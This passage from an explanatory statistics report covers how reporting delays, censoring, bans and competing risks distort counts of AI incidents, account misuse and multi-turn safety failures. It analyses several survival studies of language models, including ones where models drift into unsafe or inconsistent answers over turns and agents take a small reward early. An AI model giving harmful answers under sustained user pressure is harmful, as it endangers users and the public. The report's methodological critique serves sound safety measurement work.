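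Sorting incidents by the month of the report causes another error, which Charniga and colleagues call dynamical bias. In the triangle, 263 reports arrived in June: 180 about June incidents, 45 about May, 20 about April and 18 about March. Their average delay is 0.53 months. No June report is missing, but incidents have been rising, so recent ones with short delays are overrepresented and the average is too low. If incidents were falling, older ones with long delays would be overrepresented and the average would be too high. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping incidents by the date they happened and correcting for truncation. They warn against correcting for truncation and dynamical bias at the same time, because that makes the estimated delay too long.

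### Delays in AI incident data

For their study of self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the time between an incident and its report. The logarithm of the delay in days has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59, so the share of incidents with a report within a days is

F(a) = Φ((ln a − 2.84) / 2.59)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 30 days, ln a is 3.40, the expression in brackets is 0.22, and F is 0.59. The same calculation for other ages gives this table:

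| Time since the incidents | Share reported | Number recorded if 100 happened | Number that must have happened for 88 to be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 88% | 88 | 100 |
| 180 days | 82% | 82 | 108 |
| 90 days | 74% | 74 | 119 |
| 30 days | 59% | 59 | 150 |

In the third column, a constant number of incidents appears to fall by a third in eleven months. In the last column, a 50% increase disappears.

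The true delays may be longer than this curve suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers subtracted the incident date from the report date, dropped negative delays and those over five years, and chose the log-normal because it fitted better than two alternatives. The appendix describes no correction for truncation. Overton and colleagues correct for it by dividing the probability of each observed delay by the probability of any delay short enough to have been observed. The missing correction probably matters little for the self-driving data as a whole, because the series covers more than ten years. If incidents had occurred evenly over that period, the fitted curve implies that only about 6% would still be unreported at the end. The correction would matter much more for a category of incident that is new or growing quickly.

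A bigger problem is that the paper corrects only the last six months, a window the researchers chose because 95% of the delays they observed were no longer than that. But under their fitted curve, 18% of incidents are still unreported after six months, and it takes about 3.3 years for 95% to be reported. The average delay in their data is 170 days, ten times the fitted median of 17, which is more consistent with a long tail than with a six-month limit.

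The appendix also does not specify that the delay ends with the first news report, and the self-driving incidents average between seven and eight reports each. If the researchers included every report, later articles about old crashes would make the delays look too long. To correct a count taken from the database on a given day, an analyst needs the delay up to the date when an editor adds the incident. A delay that ends on a news article's date is too short for this, because the article comes first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that human review improves the AI Incident Database's records but slows additions.

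Deepfake incidents reach the press much faster. For those since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day and an average of 17, with 97.7% reported within four months. Using one correction factor for all AI incidents would therefore inflate recent deepfake counts and leave recent self-driving counts too low. Even for deepfakes, the correction may be too large, because the researchers let it multiply the latest month's count by up to five. If half of all incidents are reported within a day, a complete month should already contain about half its eventual total, so a factor much above two is hard to justify.

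The same data contain delays of several years for deepfakes from before 2019, which the paper attributes to people discovering old incidents later. Truncation may exaggerate the contrast with recent incidents, because by September 2025 an incident from 2018 could have a recorded delay of seven years, while any delay recorded for one from early 2024 had to be under two years.

### From AIDS to cyber attacks

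Much of the statistical work on reporting delays began with AIDS. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, credit a 1987 paper by Jeffrey Harris with first treating the delays as a statistical problem. Early corrections assumed that delays stayed the same over time. Brookmeyer and Liao (1990) and Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991) used conditional probabilities, as in the reverse-time calculation above, to follow trends. Lawless (1994) let the delay distribution vary randomly between periods. Sangari and Dallal consider the 1990 and 1991 methods prone to overfitting noise in the data and find that the 1994 method handles long delays poorly.

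In 2005 Midthune, Fay, Clegg and Feuer adapted this work to cancer registries, modeling corrections to old records as well as late additions. AI incident counts also require both adjustments, because editors can lower a past month's count by merging duplicates or rejecting a report. According to Sangari and Dallal, the cancer method requires stable delays. None of the methods can estimate delays longer than the longest observed so far.

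Sangari and Dallal's own data are closer to AI incidents. They combined several databases of cyber attacks and data breaches at US companies, where reporting delays can last for years. An attack on the hotel company Marriott in 2014, for example, became public only in 2018. The raw counts fell in the most recent years, but the corrected counts rose from 2016 onward, which agreed better with what insurers were reporting.

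The method starts with the longest delay and works down to the shortest. For each delay, it divides the number of incidents with that delay by the corrected number of incidents old enough to show it. In the triangle above, the share with a one-month delay would be 121 / (180 + 200 + 225) = 0.20, the same as F(1) − F(0). The researchers repeated the calculation for overlapping two-year windows because delays were changing. They found two groups of incidents. Between 8% and 18% seemed to come to light almost at once, and the rest took much longer. Even in the faster group, the average delay grew from under 60 days before early 2016 to around 140 days in early 2018.

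They also tested the corrections by using only what was in the databases at the end of 2017 to predict what the counts would be a year later. The predictions were close for older months and too low for recent ones. When they repeated the test with data from the end of 2018, most predictions were too high. These errors make the size of the corrected increase uncertain, but the raw decline is clearly not reliable evidence of fewer attacks.

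Many incidents were dated 1 January, apparently because someone had recorded only the year. An attack that happened in November but is dated January seems to have taken ten months longer to report than it did. The researchers left these incidents out when estimating delays and spread them across the year when counting incidents.

### Yearly totals in the AI Index

Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, publishes yearly incident counts from the AI Incident Database. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gives 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, which implies 149 for 2023. According to a footnote, the database keeps adding incidents to past years, so these totals may change.

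If both counts in this comparison date from the end of 2024, incidents from 2023 had at least a year to reach the database, while some from 2024 had only days. If reporting delays matched those fitted to self-driving car incidents, the database would have held about 91% of the eventual total for 2023 and 77% for 2024. The corrected totals would be 164 and 301, an increase of 83%. If delays instead averaged 17 days, as for deepfakes, less than 5% of the 2024 incidents would be missing, and the increase would be at most 64%. The published growth rate is probably too low in either case, but the size of the error depends on the kinds of incident in the database.

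The 2026 edition lists 362 incidents for 2025 and again lists 233 for 2024. If all incidents had the same reporting delays as self-driving ones, the 2024 figure should have risen to about 273 after another year. Either the database gained very few incidents from 2024, or Stanford HAI carried the older figure forward. If it carried the figure forward, the two counts come from snapshots taken at about the same point after each year's end, and the 55% increase between them is a fairer comparison than one based on a single later snapshot. A reader would need the date of each count to tell which happened.

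Copies of the data can stay out of date longer than the original. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes the same warning about revisions. Its page dates from April 2025, and the next update is expected in May 2026.

### Where the correction fails

Dividing by F works only if recent incidents take as long to appear as earlier ones did. A new legal deadline for reporting can suddenly make this untrue. Suppose that in the invented triangle a law had taken effect on 1 June and required companies to report every incident within days. June's count of 180 would then be almost complete, but the chain-ladder method would still raise it to 300, producing a false increase.

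A fixed reporting deadline makes it easier to correct for incidents not yet reported. California requires companies to report self-driving collisions within ten days, so a month's count should be nearly complete ten days after the month ends if they comply. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines for AI incidents in general, from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. Such deadlines would shorten delays only for the incidents they cover, and if they ran from when a company discovered an incident, they would not shorten the time before discovery.

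Reporting delays can also grow when the number of incidents rises. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) warns that the AI Incident Database's editors would soon be overwhelmed if they had to process every similar event by hand. If editors can add 100 incidents a month and 150 arrive, the database grows by 100 a month and the backlog by 50. A correction for unreported incidents that uses delays from quieter months would then be too small. The paper proposes grouping repeated incidents with the same cause as "variants" of one entry, which saves editors' time but also changes what the count measures.

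During the mpox outbreak, Overton and colleagues dealt with changing reporting delays by talking to the staff who handled the data. Laboratories added a day of processing at the end of June 2022, then stopped processing tests on Sundays in early July. The researchers edited the older records as if these practices had always applied and refitted the model. Its 95% prediction intervals then contained the final count 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the unedited data. Lison and colleagues use a more automatic method, a model that estimates the hazard of being reported at each delay and lets it vary with both the event date and the report date. A model still needs some data from after a change to detect it.

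F describes only the timing of reports that eventually arrive, so it can't account for incidents that nobody ever reports. A corrected count of 300 estimates the number of eventual reports. If the unreported share is constant, it cancels out of the trend. Lison and colleagues explain that a slow change in that share causes a small but continuing error in estimates of an epidemic's growth, while a sudden change causes a larger, temporary error. In the mpox data, the share of cases with a recorded date of first symptoms fell from over 90% before June to about 50% by mid-July, and the nowcast based on those dates was first too high and then too low.

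The records must also include the right dates. The mpox database stored the date each case was reported, but staff often added the date of first symptoms later, and nobody had kept daily copies. The researchers had to estimate from early analysis that the true delay was about two days longer than the recorded one. A developer can avoid this by storing the date each flag or verdict entered the system and never overwriting it, or by saving a dated copy of the table every day.

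With very small counts, even a correct delay distribution is of little help. For a month that has just ended, the self-driving curve gives an average chance of 44% that an incident has already been reported, so the corrected count is the number of reports divided by 0.44. If three incidents happened that month, there is about a 17% chance that none has been reported yet, which gives a corrected count of zero, and about a 9% chance that all three have, which gives 6.8. With monthly counts as low as those for self-driving cars, errors of this size could hide or create a trend. Overton and colleagues therefore publish a range for each recent day that allows for random variation in the reports still to come.

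Abraham and colleagues place self-driving incidents in the "rapid expansion" phase as of February 2025 because the corrected count for that final month was four. They forecast that the number will fall back to about 0.8 a month. For a continuously updated dashboard, they suggest accepting a move to a lower-risk phase only after a decline has lasted for a set number of months. The same waiting period should apply to a rise that depends on the correction.

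## New models and new accounts watched for less time

Even if every event reached the records at once, a new model would have had less time than an old one to accumulate events. Suppose a developer puts new customers on a new model and leaves existing customers on the old one. On both models, 1% of the accounts that are still clean at the start of a month get their first flag during that month. The developer has watched the old model's accounts for 12 months and the new model's for three. The shares ever flagged are:

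- old model: 1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%
- new model: 1 − 0.99³ = 3.0%

The new model looks almost four times safer, although the hazard is the same.

Dividing flags by account-months gives 1% a month for both models, but this works only because the hazard is constant. If the hazard were instead 3% a month for an account's first three months and 0.5% after that, again on both models, the old model's rate over 12 months would be about 1.2% per account-month and the new model's would be 3%. The new model would look more than twice as dangerous.

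### Accounts that have not finished their first year

Suppose the developer wants a single figure for the share of accounts that get a flag within 12 months. Each model has 1,000 accounts and a constant hazard of 1% a month, so 114 of the old accounts and 30 of the new ones have flags. The other 970 new accounts have no flags yet, but nine of their 12 months remain.

| Treatment of the 970 unfinished accounts | Calculation | Estimated share flagged within 12 months |
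|---|---|---|
| Count them as clean | 144/2,000 | 7.2% |
| Drop them | 144/1,030 | 14.0% |
| Keep them in the risk set for three months (Kaplan-Meier) | 1 − 0.99¹² | 11.4% |

Counting unfinished accounts as clean gives too low a figure, because some of them will get flags later. Dropping them, so that only accounts with a known outcome remain, gives too high a figure. After three months, a new account has a known outcome only if it already has a flag, so this method keeps every flagged new account and removes every clean one. For the new model alone, it gives 30 out of 30, or 100%.

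### How growth lowers the share ever flagged

A fast-growing product has many young accounts, and this lowers the share ever flagged even if no account's risk changes. If sign-ups have grown by a fraction g every month for a long time, and the hazard is h per month, then

share ever flagged = h / (h + g)

The formula averages 1 − (1 − h)ᵃ over accounts of every age a, where each month's accounts outnumber the previous month's by a factor of 1 + g. It assumes that accounts stay in the table after a flag. With a hazard of 1% a month, it gives:

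| Monthly growth in sign-ups | Average account age | Share ever flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 16.7% |
| 10% | 10 months | 9.1% |
| 20% | 5 months | 4.8% |

If monthly growth in accounts rises from 5% to 20% and stays there, the share of accounts ever flagged eventually falls by more than two-thirds. When growth slows again, the share rises, and the developer may wrongly conclude that its safeguards are getting worse.

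### Loan vintages

Lenders have long faced the same problem, because many loans go bad only after a year or more. *Curve Taxonomy*, a chapter on credit risk, says late payments on retail loans peak at about two years. It describes a manager who could approve many risky loans, take credit for the first year's revenue, and leave before the losses arrive. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities*, a guide for US bank examiners, lists rapid portfolio growth as a red flag.

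Lenders solve this with vintage analysis, which Oracle's *ECL Computation Using Hybrid Vintage Model* describes as measuring losses in a pool of similar loans that started in the same period. Analysts draw a curve for each pool, or vintage, and compare the curves at the same loan age. Experian's *Vintage Analysis Recent Findings* used this method on US bank cards and found more payments at least 30 days late in the 2005 to 2008 vintages than in older ones. Cards issued in the second quarter of 2007 did worst by far.

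The same method works for accounts. In this invented example, the developer opens four groups of accounts during a year and checks them at the end of December. The hazard is 1% a month for the first three groups and 1.5% for the last.

| Accounts opened | Follow-up | Ever flagged | Flagged within 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 12 months | 11.4% | 3.0% |
| 1 April | 9 months | 8.6% | 3.0% |
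| 1 July | 6 months | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 October | 3 months | 4.4% | 4.4% |

By share ever flagged, the October accounts look the best of the four. At equal age, they are the worst.

A comparison at equal age doesn't explain the difference it finds. The Central Bank of Ireland's *vintage effects in loan performance models* lists several reasons why mortgages from different years perform differently, including the share of first-time borrowers and how carefully lenders checked documents. Some investors claimed they would live in the property and defaulted at high rates. The October accounts may likewise have a worse model or riskier customers. Season can also matter, because accounts opened in October spend their first three months in a different part of the year from those opened in July. Experian found a yearly pattern of late payments in every card vintage.

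### Comparing groups over the same follow-up

To compare groups at a fixed age, an analyst picks an age that accounts in every group have reached, such as three months, and keeps every account that opened at least that long ago. The analyst must choose accounts by opening date alone. Adding a two-month-old account because it already has a flag would repeat the error of dropping unfinished cases. The analyst then ignores any flags that older accounts got after three months. If reviewers take a month to confirm a flag, the accounts need to have opened at least four months ago.

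This method discards a lot of data. In the opening example, it uses only 30 of the old model's 114 flags. With 1,000 accounts per model and a true rate of 3.0% for both, the measured rates could differ by chance by 1.5 percentage points, half the true rate. The comparison also can't detect an increase in misuse that begins only after the third month.

**Kaplan-Meier curves** use more of the data, because an account only five weeks old still counts in the risk set for those five weeks. The analyst draws one curve for each model or cohort and compares the curves up to the point where the shorter one ends.

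Combining all accounts in one curve extends it to later months but brings back the bias that separate cohort curves remove. If the four groups in the table above are the same size, the combined curve gives an estimate of about 11.7% of accounts flagged within 12 months. The October accounts contribute nothing to that curve after month 3, and if their hazard stays at 1.5% a month, 16.6% of them will be flagged within 12 months.

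**Restricted mean survival time** reduces each curve to one number, the average time without an event up to a chosen limit τ:

RMST(τ) = area under S(t) from 0 to τ

For the six accounts in the earlier Kaplan-Meier example, the area under the curve up to six months is 1 + 0.83 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.44 + 0.22 = 3.83, so an account stays clean for an average of 3.83 of its first six months. Unlike the share flagged by a fixed age, this average depends on when the flags come. If 8% of accounts get a flag within a year, the average is 11.12 clean months when all the flags come at the end of month 1 and 11.92 when they come at the end of month 11.

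The measure requires the same τ for both groups, and τ can't exceed the shorter follow-up. Rare events also barely change the result. Over their first three months, the October accounts average 2.955 clean months and the other groups 2.970, so a 50% higher hazard appears as a difference of less than half a day.

### Estimating what happens after follow-up ends

None of these methods shows what will happen to the new model's accounts after month 3. Suppose the developer has 1,000 of them and 30 have flags. If every account has a hazard of 1% a month, 11.4% will have a flag by month 12. If instead only 6% of customers will ever misuse the model, and half of those who haven't yet done so start in each three-month period, the share will be only 5.6%. The running totals for the first three months would be 10, 20 and 30 flags in the first case and 12, 22 and 30 in the second. These are too close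 to tell apart reliably, so any forecast for month 12 depends on an assumption about the hazard after month 3.

Online advertising has a well-developed way of making such assumptions explicit. Advertisers want to know how many clicks lead to a purchase or other "conversion". Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* warns that recent results may look weak because some people who clicked have not converted yet, and that conversions can arrive up to 90 days after a click.

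Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, estimates the chance of conversion and the delay together. Let p be the probability that a click ever converts, and let the delay for those that do follow an exponential distribution with rate λ per day. The contribution of each click to the likelihood is then:

- converted after d days: p · λe^(−λd)
- not converted after a days: (1 − p) + p · e^(−λa)

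The second expression covers both clicks that will never convert and clicks that haven't converted yet. Both p and λ vary with features of the ad and the user, and fitting the model means choosing the values that make the whole record most likely. If p is 30% and the average delay is four days, a click with no conversion after one day still has a 25% chance of converting. After 12 days the chance is 2%. The model therefore treats old unconverted clicks as almost certain failures and gives new ones little weight.

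Chapelle reported good results on real traffic logs. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) also found that models of the delay predicted probabilities better than other methods for clicks with delayed conversions. However, Chapelle's model was somewhat unstable on a public dataset, and the paper suggests that the real delays were not exponential. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) let the data determine the shape of the delay distribution and predicted better than the exponential version on a real dataset.

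Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, had less success with Chapelle's model. They applied it to two months of clicks from the advertising company Criteo, training it 40 times on a random tenth of the data. The fitting procedure often failed to converge, especially in the first two weeks, when few conversions had arrived. The model performed poorly even after they removed the failed runs.

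They also ran simulations, in which the true conversion rate is known. With a rate of about 30% and exponential delays averaging four days, treating every unconverted click as final gave an estimate about 5 percentage points too low even after two months. Chapelle's model was off by less than 0.7 points in the second month. When the delays were not exponential, the model's error did not disappear with more data. The model also did badly when conversions were rare (10%) and slow (seven days on average).

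The last result is a reason for caution in applying the model to misuse, which is usually much rarer than 10% and can take months to appear. Advertisers can also stop counting conversions after a set time, such as 30 days after the click. Misuse has no natural deadline, so a developer would have to define p as the chance of misuse within a fixed period, such as a year.

Safari and colleagues propose a simpler correction. If all clicks have the same p, it reduces to

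p = observed share converted / average of H(a)

where H(a) is the share of eventual conversions that arrive within a days. This is the same idea as dividing an incident count by the share already reported. It still needs an estimate of H from older clicks, and that estimate can be wrong for a new model.

### Survival studies of conversations

Language-model researchers have begun to apply survival analysis to conversations, measuring time in turns or steps. Two of three such studies, *Time-To-Inconsistency* and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, supplied the definitions of hazard and censoring given earlier. The third, *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests a safety training method for models that handle both images and text.

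| Study | Event | Horizon | Censored if | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Time-To-Inconsistency*, October 2025 | First wrong answer after a correct start | 8 turns | Still correct at turn 8 | 36,951 turns, 9 models |
| Hu and colleagues, April 2026 | First answer scoring below 2 for safety, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 10 turns | Still safe after 10 turns | 3,227 test dialogues, 2 model sizes |
| *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, September 2026 | First time an agent takes a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one | 20 steps | Still waiting at the end | 84,540 runs, 8 model families |

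In the October 2025 study, 88 of 140 test conversations failed, on average at turn 5.7. A warning system based on a survival model raised an alert before 76% of these failures. It also raised one in 19% of the 52 conversations that were still correct at turn 8. The paper counts these unfinished conversations as safe, which is an error because some might have failed at turn 9. A few of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been right.

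The study also reports that sudden changes between a user's prompts raise the risk of failure, while a large total amount of change over the conversation is "protective". Total change can only increase with each turn, so longer conversations tend to have more of it. The paper argues that the effect is real because two kinds of survival model agree on it, but one of them uses a single summary for each conversation. If that summary covers the whole conversation, lasting longer will itself raise the total. The paper also describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most total change, and these failed sooner, which contradicts the claim of protection.

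Hu and colleagues found that their training kept models safe for longer on all five parts of the test. The share of dialogues that passed their multi-turn safety threshold rose from 13% to 56% for the smaller model and from 25% to 65% for the larger one. The survival curves are harder to interpret because the test dialogues range from one to ten turns, with an average of 6.3. A four-turn dialogue that stays safe should leave the risk set after turn 4, because counting it as safe through turn 10 would make the curve too high. The censoring rule in the paper's main text covers only dialogues that reach turn 10. Harmful requests also enter the dialogues at different points after a safe opening, so the timing of failures partly reflects how the researchers wrote the test.

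In the September 2026 study, about 82% of runs reached the end without a claim, and 6% ended at the first step. The paper gives a median time to claim of 17 steps, but a survival curve that never falls below 0.8 has no median. The 17-step figure may be an average of medians from separate experimental conditions, since the paper presents similar figures that way.

The restricted mean of 16.47 steps is also too low if each run without a claim counted for 20 steps, because those runs alone would contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49. Numbering the steps from 0 to 19, as the paper does in one place, would resolve this. The runs without a claim would then contribute 0.8245 × 19 = 15.67, and the others would have lasted 4.6 steps on average.

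### From test conversations to real ones

When researchers stop every test at turn 8, the stopping point does not depend on the risk of failure. The Kaplan-Meier curve then equals the share of conversations that have not failed by each turn, and it allows a fair comparison of models on the same prompts. But real users stop when they have what they want, lose interest or give up, so the people still talking at turn 8 may be very different from those who left at turn 2.

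For example, suppose the user in 900 of 1,000 real conversations asks an ordinary question and leaves after two turns, with a 1% chance of a harmful answer at each turn. In the other 100, the user pushes for harmful content for up to eight turns, with a 10% chance of a harmful answer at each turn. For any given user, the model is equally safe at every turn.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversations that actually contain a harmful answer | 7.5% |
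| Conversations that would contain one if every user stayed for eight turns | 12.6% |
| Kaplan-Meier estimate at turn 8, with ordinary users censored when they leave | 49% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is far from both other figures because, after turn 2, it is based only on the persistent users. The hazard also seems to jump from 1.8% at turn 2 to 10% at turn 3, which a developer could mistake for the model getting worse in long conversations.

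A test with a fixed horizon avoids this problem, but its result applies to real use only if the prompts and the conversation lengths match. If a model fails at 5% of turns in a test, 34% of eight-turn conversations will contain a failure. Suppose that 60% of real conversations last one turn, 30% last three and 10% last eight. Then the expected share is

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 14.3% + 0.1 × 33.7% = 10.6%

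This calculation assumes that the risk per turn is the same in short and long conversations, and that real users apply as much pressure as the test does. The second assumption is false for *Time-To-Inconsistency*, where every follow-up prompt is adversarial. The curve also depends on the mix of test conditions, such as personas. In the September 2026 study, giving an agent a child persona instead of an adult one multiplied the odds of a claim at each step by 8.65. The paper acknowledges that its controlled setting is not a proxy for full deployment.

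The model can also affect how long people stay. If one model firmly refuses a harmful request and the user leaves, while another gives vague answers that encourage the user to keep trying, the second will face more attempts per conversation. A test that gives both models eight turns measures their resistance to the same pressure but misses this difference. To include it, researchers could let a simulated user decide when to quit, using real logs to set how often people leave after a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

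## Bans, departures and model retirement as reasons observation ends

Users decide when to leave, and developers decide which accounts to close and which models to retire. When these decisions are related to the risk of the event, censoring is informative. Compared with the hazard across all units if none had left, the estimate is too low when riskier units leave and too high when safer ones do.

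### Four exits

**Bans** usually make the estimated hazard of misuse too low. Suppose that 200 of a developer's 1,000 accounts each have a 10% chance of a first confirmed misuse next month, and the other 800 each have a 1.25% chance. If all the accounts stayed open, the developer should expect 30 first misuses, a hazard of 3.0%. But suppose that at the start of the month it bans 150 of the risky accounts on suspicion, and 80 of the lower-risk accounts close for ordinary reasons. It should then expect 14 first misuses among the remaining 770 accounts, a hazard of 1.8%.

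This applies only to bans that come before the event, because an account with a confirmed misuse has already left the risk set.

Waiting lists for liver transplants have a similar problem, because a patient's blood results predict both death and removal from the list. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* counts a patient's death as a death on the list if it happened within 90 days of removal for other reasons. A developer can similarly recover some lost events by finishing its review of a banned account's stored conversations and dating any misuse to the day it happened.

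**Departures after a bad experience** can bias the estimate in either direction. If the event is a harmful answer, users whose questions the model handles badly are the most likely to leave, so the hazard estimated from the remaining users is too low. Some users leave because of a harmful answer they never reported, and the log records them as censored when it should record an event. If the event is misuse, the average risk of the remaining accounts falls when a fraudster gives up after several refusals and rises when an ordinary customer leaves because of needless refusals.

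**Abandoned conversations** can also bias the estimate in either direction. In the earlier example of ordinary and persistent users, satisfied people left early and the estimate came out far too high. It comes out too low when people quit because the answers are getting worse. Suppose 100 conversations reach turn 5, and 10 of them are about to go wrong. If the users in six of those 10 give up first, the measured hazard at the next turn is 4 in 94, or 4.3%, instead of 10%.

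**Model retirement** causes no bias of this kind if the developer switches the model off for everyone on a date unrelated to its behavior. A gradual retirement can cause it, because the customers who stay on the old version until the last day may prefer its weaker safeguards. The model's final months would then look worse than if all its users had stayed.

Retirement can also distort comparisons of models by time since release. Suppose a developer has ten equally popular models. Eight cause one incident per 10,000 conversations and two cause five, for an average of 1.8. If the developer withdraws the two worse models after six months, the average for models older than six months is 1.0. Models would seem to get safer with age, although none of them changed.

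### Users who return under a new account

A ban ends the observation of an account, but its owner may carry on elsewhere. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, described such a case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account in June 2025, but its system for detecting repeat violators missed a second account belonging to the same person. The company found the second account only after police had named the user as the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026). A table with one row per account would list this person as two unrelated customers.

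When banned users return on new accounts, they raise the misuse rate among new accounts. Suppose 10,000 new people open accounts every month, and 100 of them misuse the model and get banned within the month. If half of all banned users open another account the following month, misuse the model and get banned again, bans settle at 200 a month, half of them on returning users. The misuse rate among new accounts is then 200/10,100, or 2.0%, though only 1% of new people ever misuse the model.

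Ordinary customers who return with new accounts also cause errors, because their account age restarts at zero. A developer that can link some accounts to one person through payment details or phone numbers can calculate rates per person as well as per account. Missed links will still make bans look more effective than they are.

### Two questions about the same accounts

A competing event is one that makes the event of interest impossible. For an account's first incident, closing the account is a competing event. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, distinguish two risks that analysts often confuse:

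- **Net risk** is the share of units that would have the event if something eliminated the competing events. For accounts, it measures how risky they would be if nobody left.
- **Crude risk**, or cumulative incidence, is the share that will have the event with the competing events left in place. It measures how many incidents will occur, given that people leave.

Suppose a developer opens 1,000 accounts. Each month, 2% of the accounts that are still open and incident-free have their first incident, and 10% leave.

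| Month | Open and clean at the start | First incidents | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 880 | 17.6 | 88 |
| 3 | 774.4 | 15.5 | 77.4 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 12 | 245.1 | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Total for the year | 215.7 left at the end | 130.7 | 653.6 |

The Kaplan-Meier method treats departures as censored. Each month contributes a factor of 0.98, so the estimated share with an incident by month 12 is 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5%. This is the net risk if those who left had the same hazard as those who stayed.

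The Aalen-Johansen estimator gives the crude risk:

F(t) = Σ S(tᵢ₋₁) × dᵢ / nᵢ, added over all event times tᵢ up to t

As before, dᵢ is the number of incidents and nᵢ the size of the risk set. S(tᵢ₋₁) is the share of accounts that have neither had an incident nor left by the previous event time. The Kaplan-Meier curve falls only when there is an incident, but this S also falls when someone leaves, since a closed account can't have an incident later. In the example, it shrinks by a factor of 0.88 each month:

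F(12) = 0.02 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + … + 0.88¹¹) = 13.1%

The table gives the same answer, 130.7 out of 1,000. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* notes that the estimator always equals this simple fraction when follow-up is complete. It is useful when some accounts are too new to have been observed for 12 months. Those accounts are censored at the closing date, while departures still count as competing events.

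A developer planning how many reviewers to hire needs the 13.1% figure, because using 21.5% would lead it to expect 215 cases when only 131 will arrive. The 21.5% figure is more relevant to whether the model's safeguards are strong enough, because departures can't lower it. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events are at least as numerous as the event of interest, or when they make up more than 10%. The example easily meets both conditions.

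The choice also matters when comparing two models. Suppose a new model has the same 2% hazard, but users dislike it and 20% leave each month instead of 10%. The crude risk falls from 13.1% to 8.6%, even though the monthly risk for an open account hasn't changed. Young and colleagues call the difference in crude risk the total effect, which includes any effect through the competing event. The difference in net risk, which is zero here, is a direct effect.

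Reporting the cumulative incidence of departures alongside that of incidents shows the cause. In this case, departures over the year rise from 65% to 86%. For medical studies, *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) favors modeling both quantities over using cure models, in which some share of patients will never have the event. The model of delayed advertising conversions described earlier resembles a cure model. The share of accounts that would "ever" misuse a model is also hard to define when most accounts close first.

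### Weighting the accounts that stay

If a developer knows why accounts leave, it can correct the estimate of net risk. *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) used inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, which gives extra weight to the people still under observation who most resemble those who left. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their estimated probability of remaining under observation.

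Take the 1,000 accounts from the example of bans, and suppose the developer had logged a risk score for each account before any of them left:

| Risk score | Accounts | Left or banned | Still observed | Chance of remaining | Weight | First misuses | Weighted misuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Low | 800 | 80 | 720 | 90% | 1.11 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 | 770 | | | 14 | 30 |

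Each remaining high-risk account is weighted to represent itself and three that left. The weighted estimate is 30/1,000 = 3.0%, which matches the true hazard, while the unweighted estimate is 14/770 = 1.8%. The weighted estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points compared with 0.5 for the unweighted one, because five observed misuses make up two-thirds of the weighted total.

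Over several months, the weights multiply. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, give the weight of unit i at visit v as

Wᵢᵥ = ∏ 1 / (1 − pᵢₖ), multiplied over k = 1 to v

where pᵢₖ is the estimated chance that unit i leaves at visit k, given that it has stayed until then. If a high-risk account survives one month with a 75% chance of leaving and another with a 50% chance, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. The analyst then uses these weights in the ordinary Kaplan-Meier formula. Xuan and colleagues recommend replacing the 1 in each fraction with the overall chance of staying, which makes the weights less extreme and the estimate more precise.

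To calculate the weights, a developer must log the date and reason for every exit, along with everything that affects both the chance of leaving and the risk of the event. These values must date from before the exit, because a score updated after a ban will partly reflect the ban. Bans and voluntary departures have different causes, so it is usually better to model them separately.

The method fails if reviewers act on information that isn't in the log. Suppose they also looked at payment details, and the 150 high-risk accounts that left would each have had a 20% chance of misuse instead of 10%. The true total would then be 45, with 30 from those accounts, five from the high-risk accounts that stayed and 10 from the low-risk group. The weighted estimate would still be 30.

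It also fails if some accounts are certain to leave. If a rule closes every account with a score above 90, none remain to represent those that were closed, and Xuan and colleagues warn of strong selection bias. A developer could leave a random sample of these accounts open, but doing so would be hard to justify when the misuse is serious. It is safer to estimate the net risk only for accounts below the threshold, and to treat rule-based bans as competing events when estimating how many incidents will occur.

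In simulated trials, Xuan and colleagues found that weighting did better than simply censoring people in most situations, even with an imperfect choice of variables. The exception was an unusual case in which two sources of bias canceled each other out.

### Best-case and worst-case bounds

Kaplan and Meier noted that the observed times and exits alone cannot show whether censoring is independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for any number of competing risks.

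Tsiatis also gave an example of how large the error can be. It has two causes of death, and the chance of escaping the first until time t₁ and the second until time t₂ is

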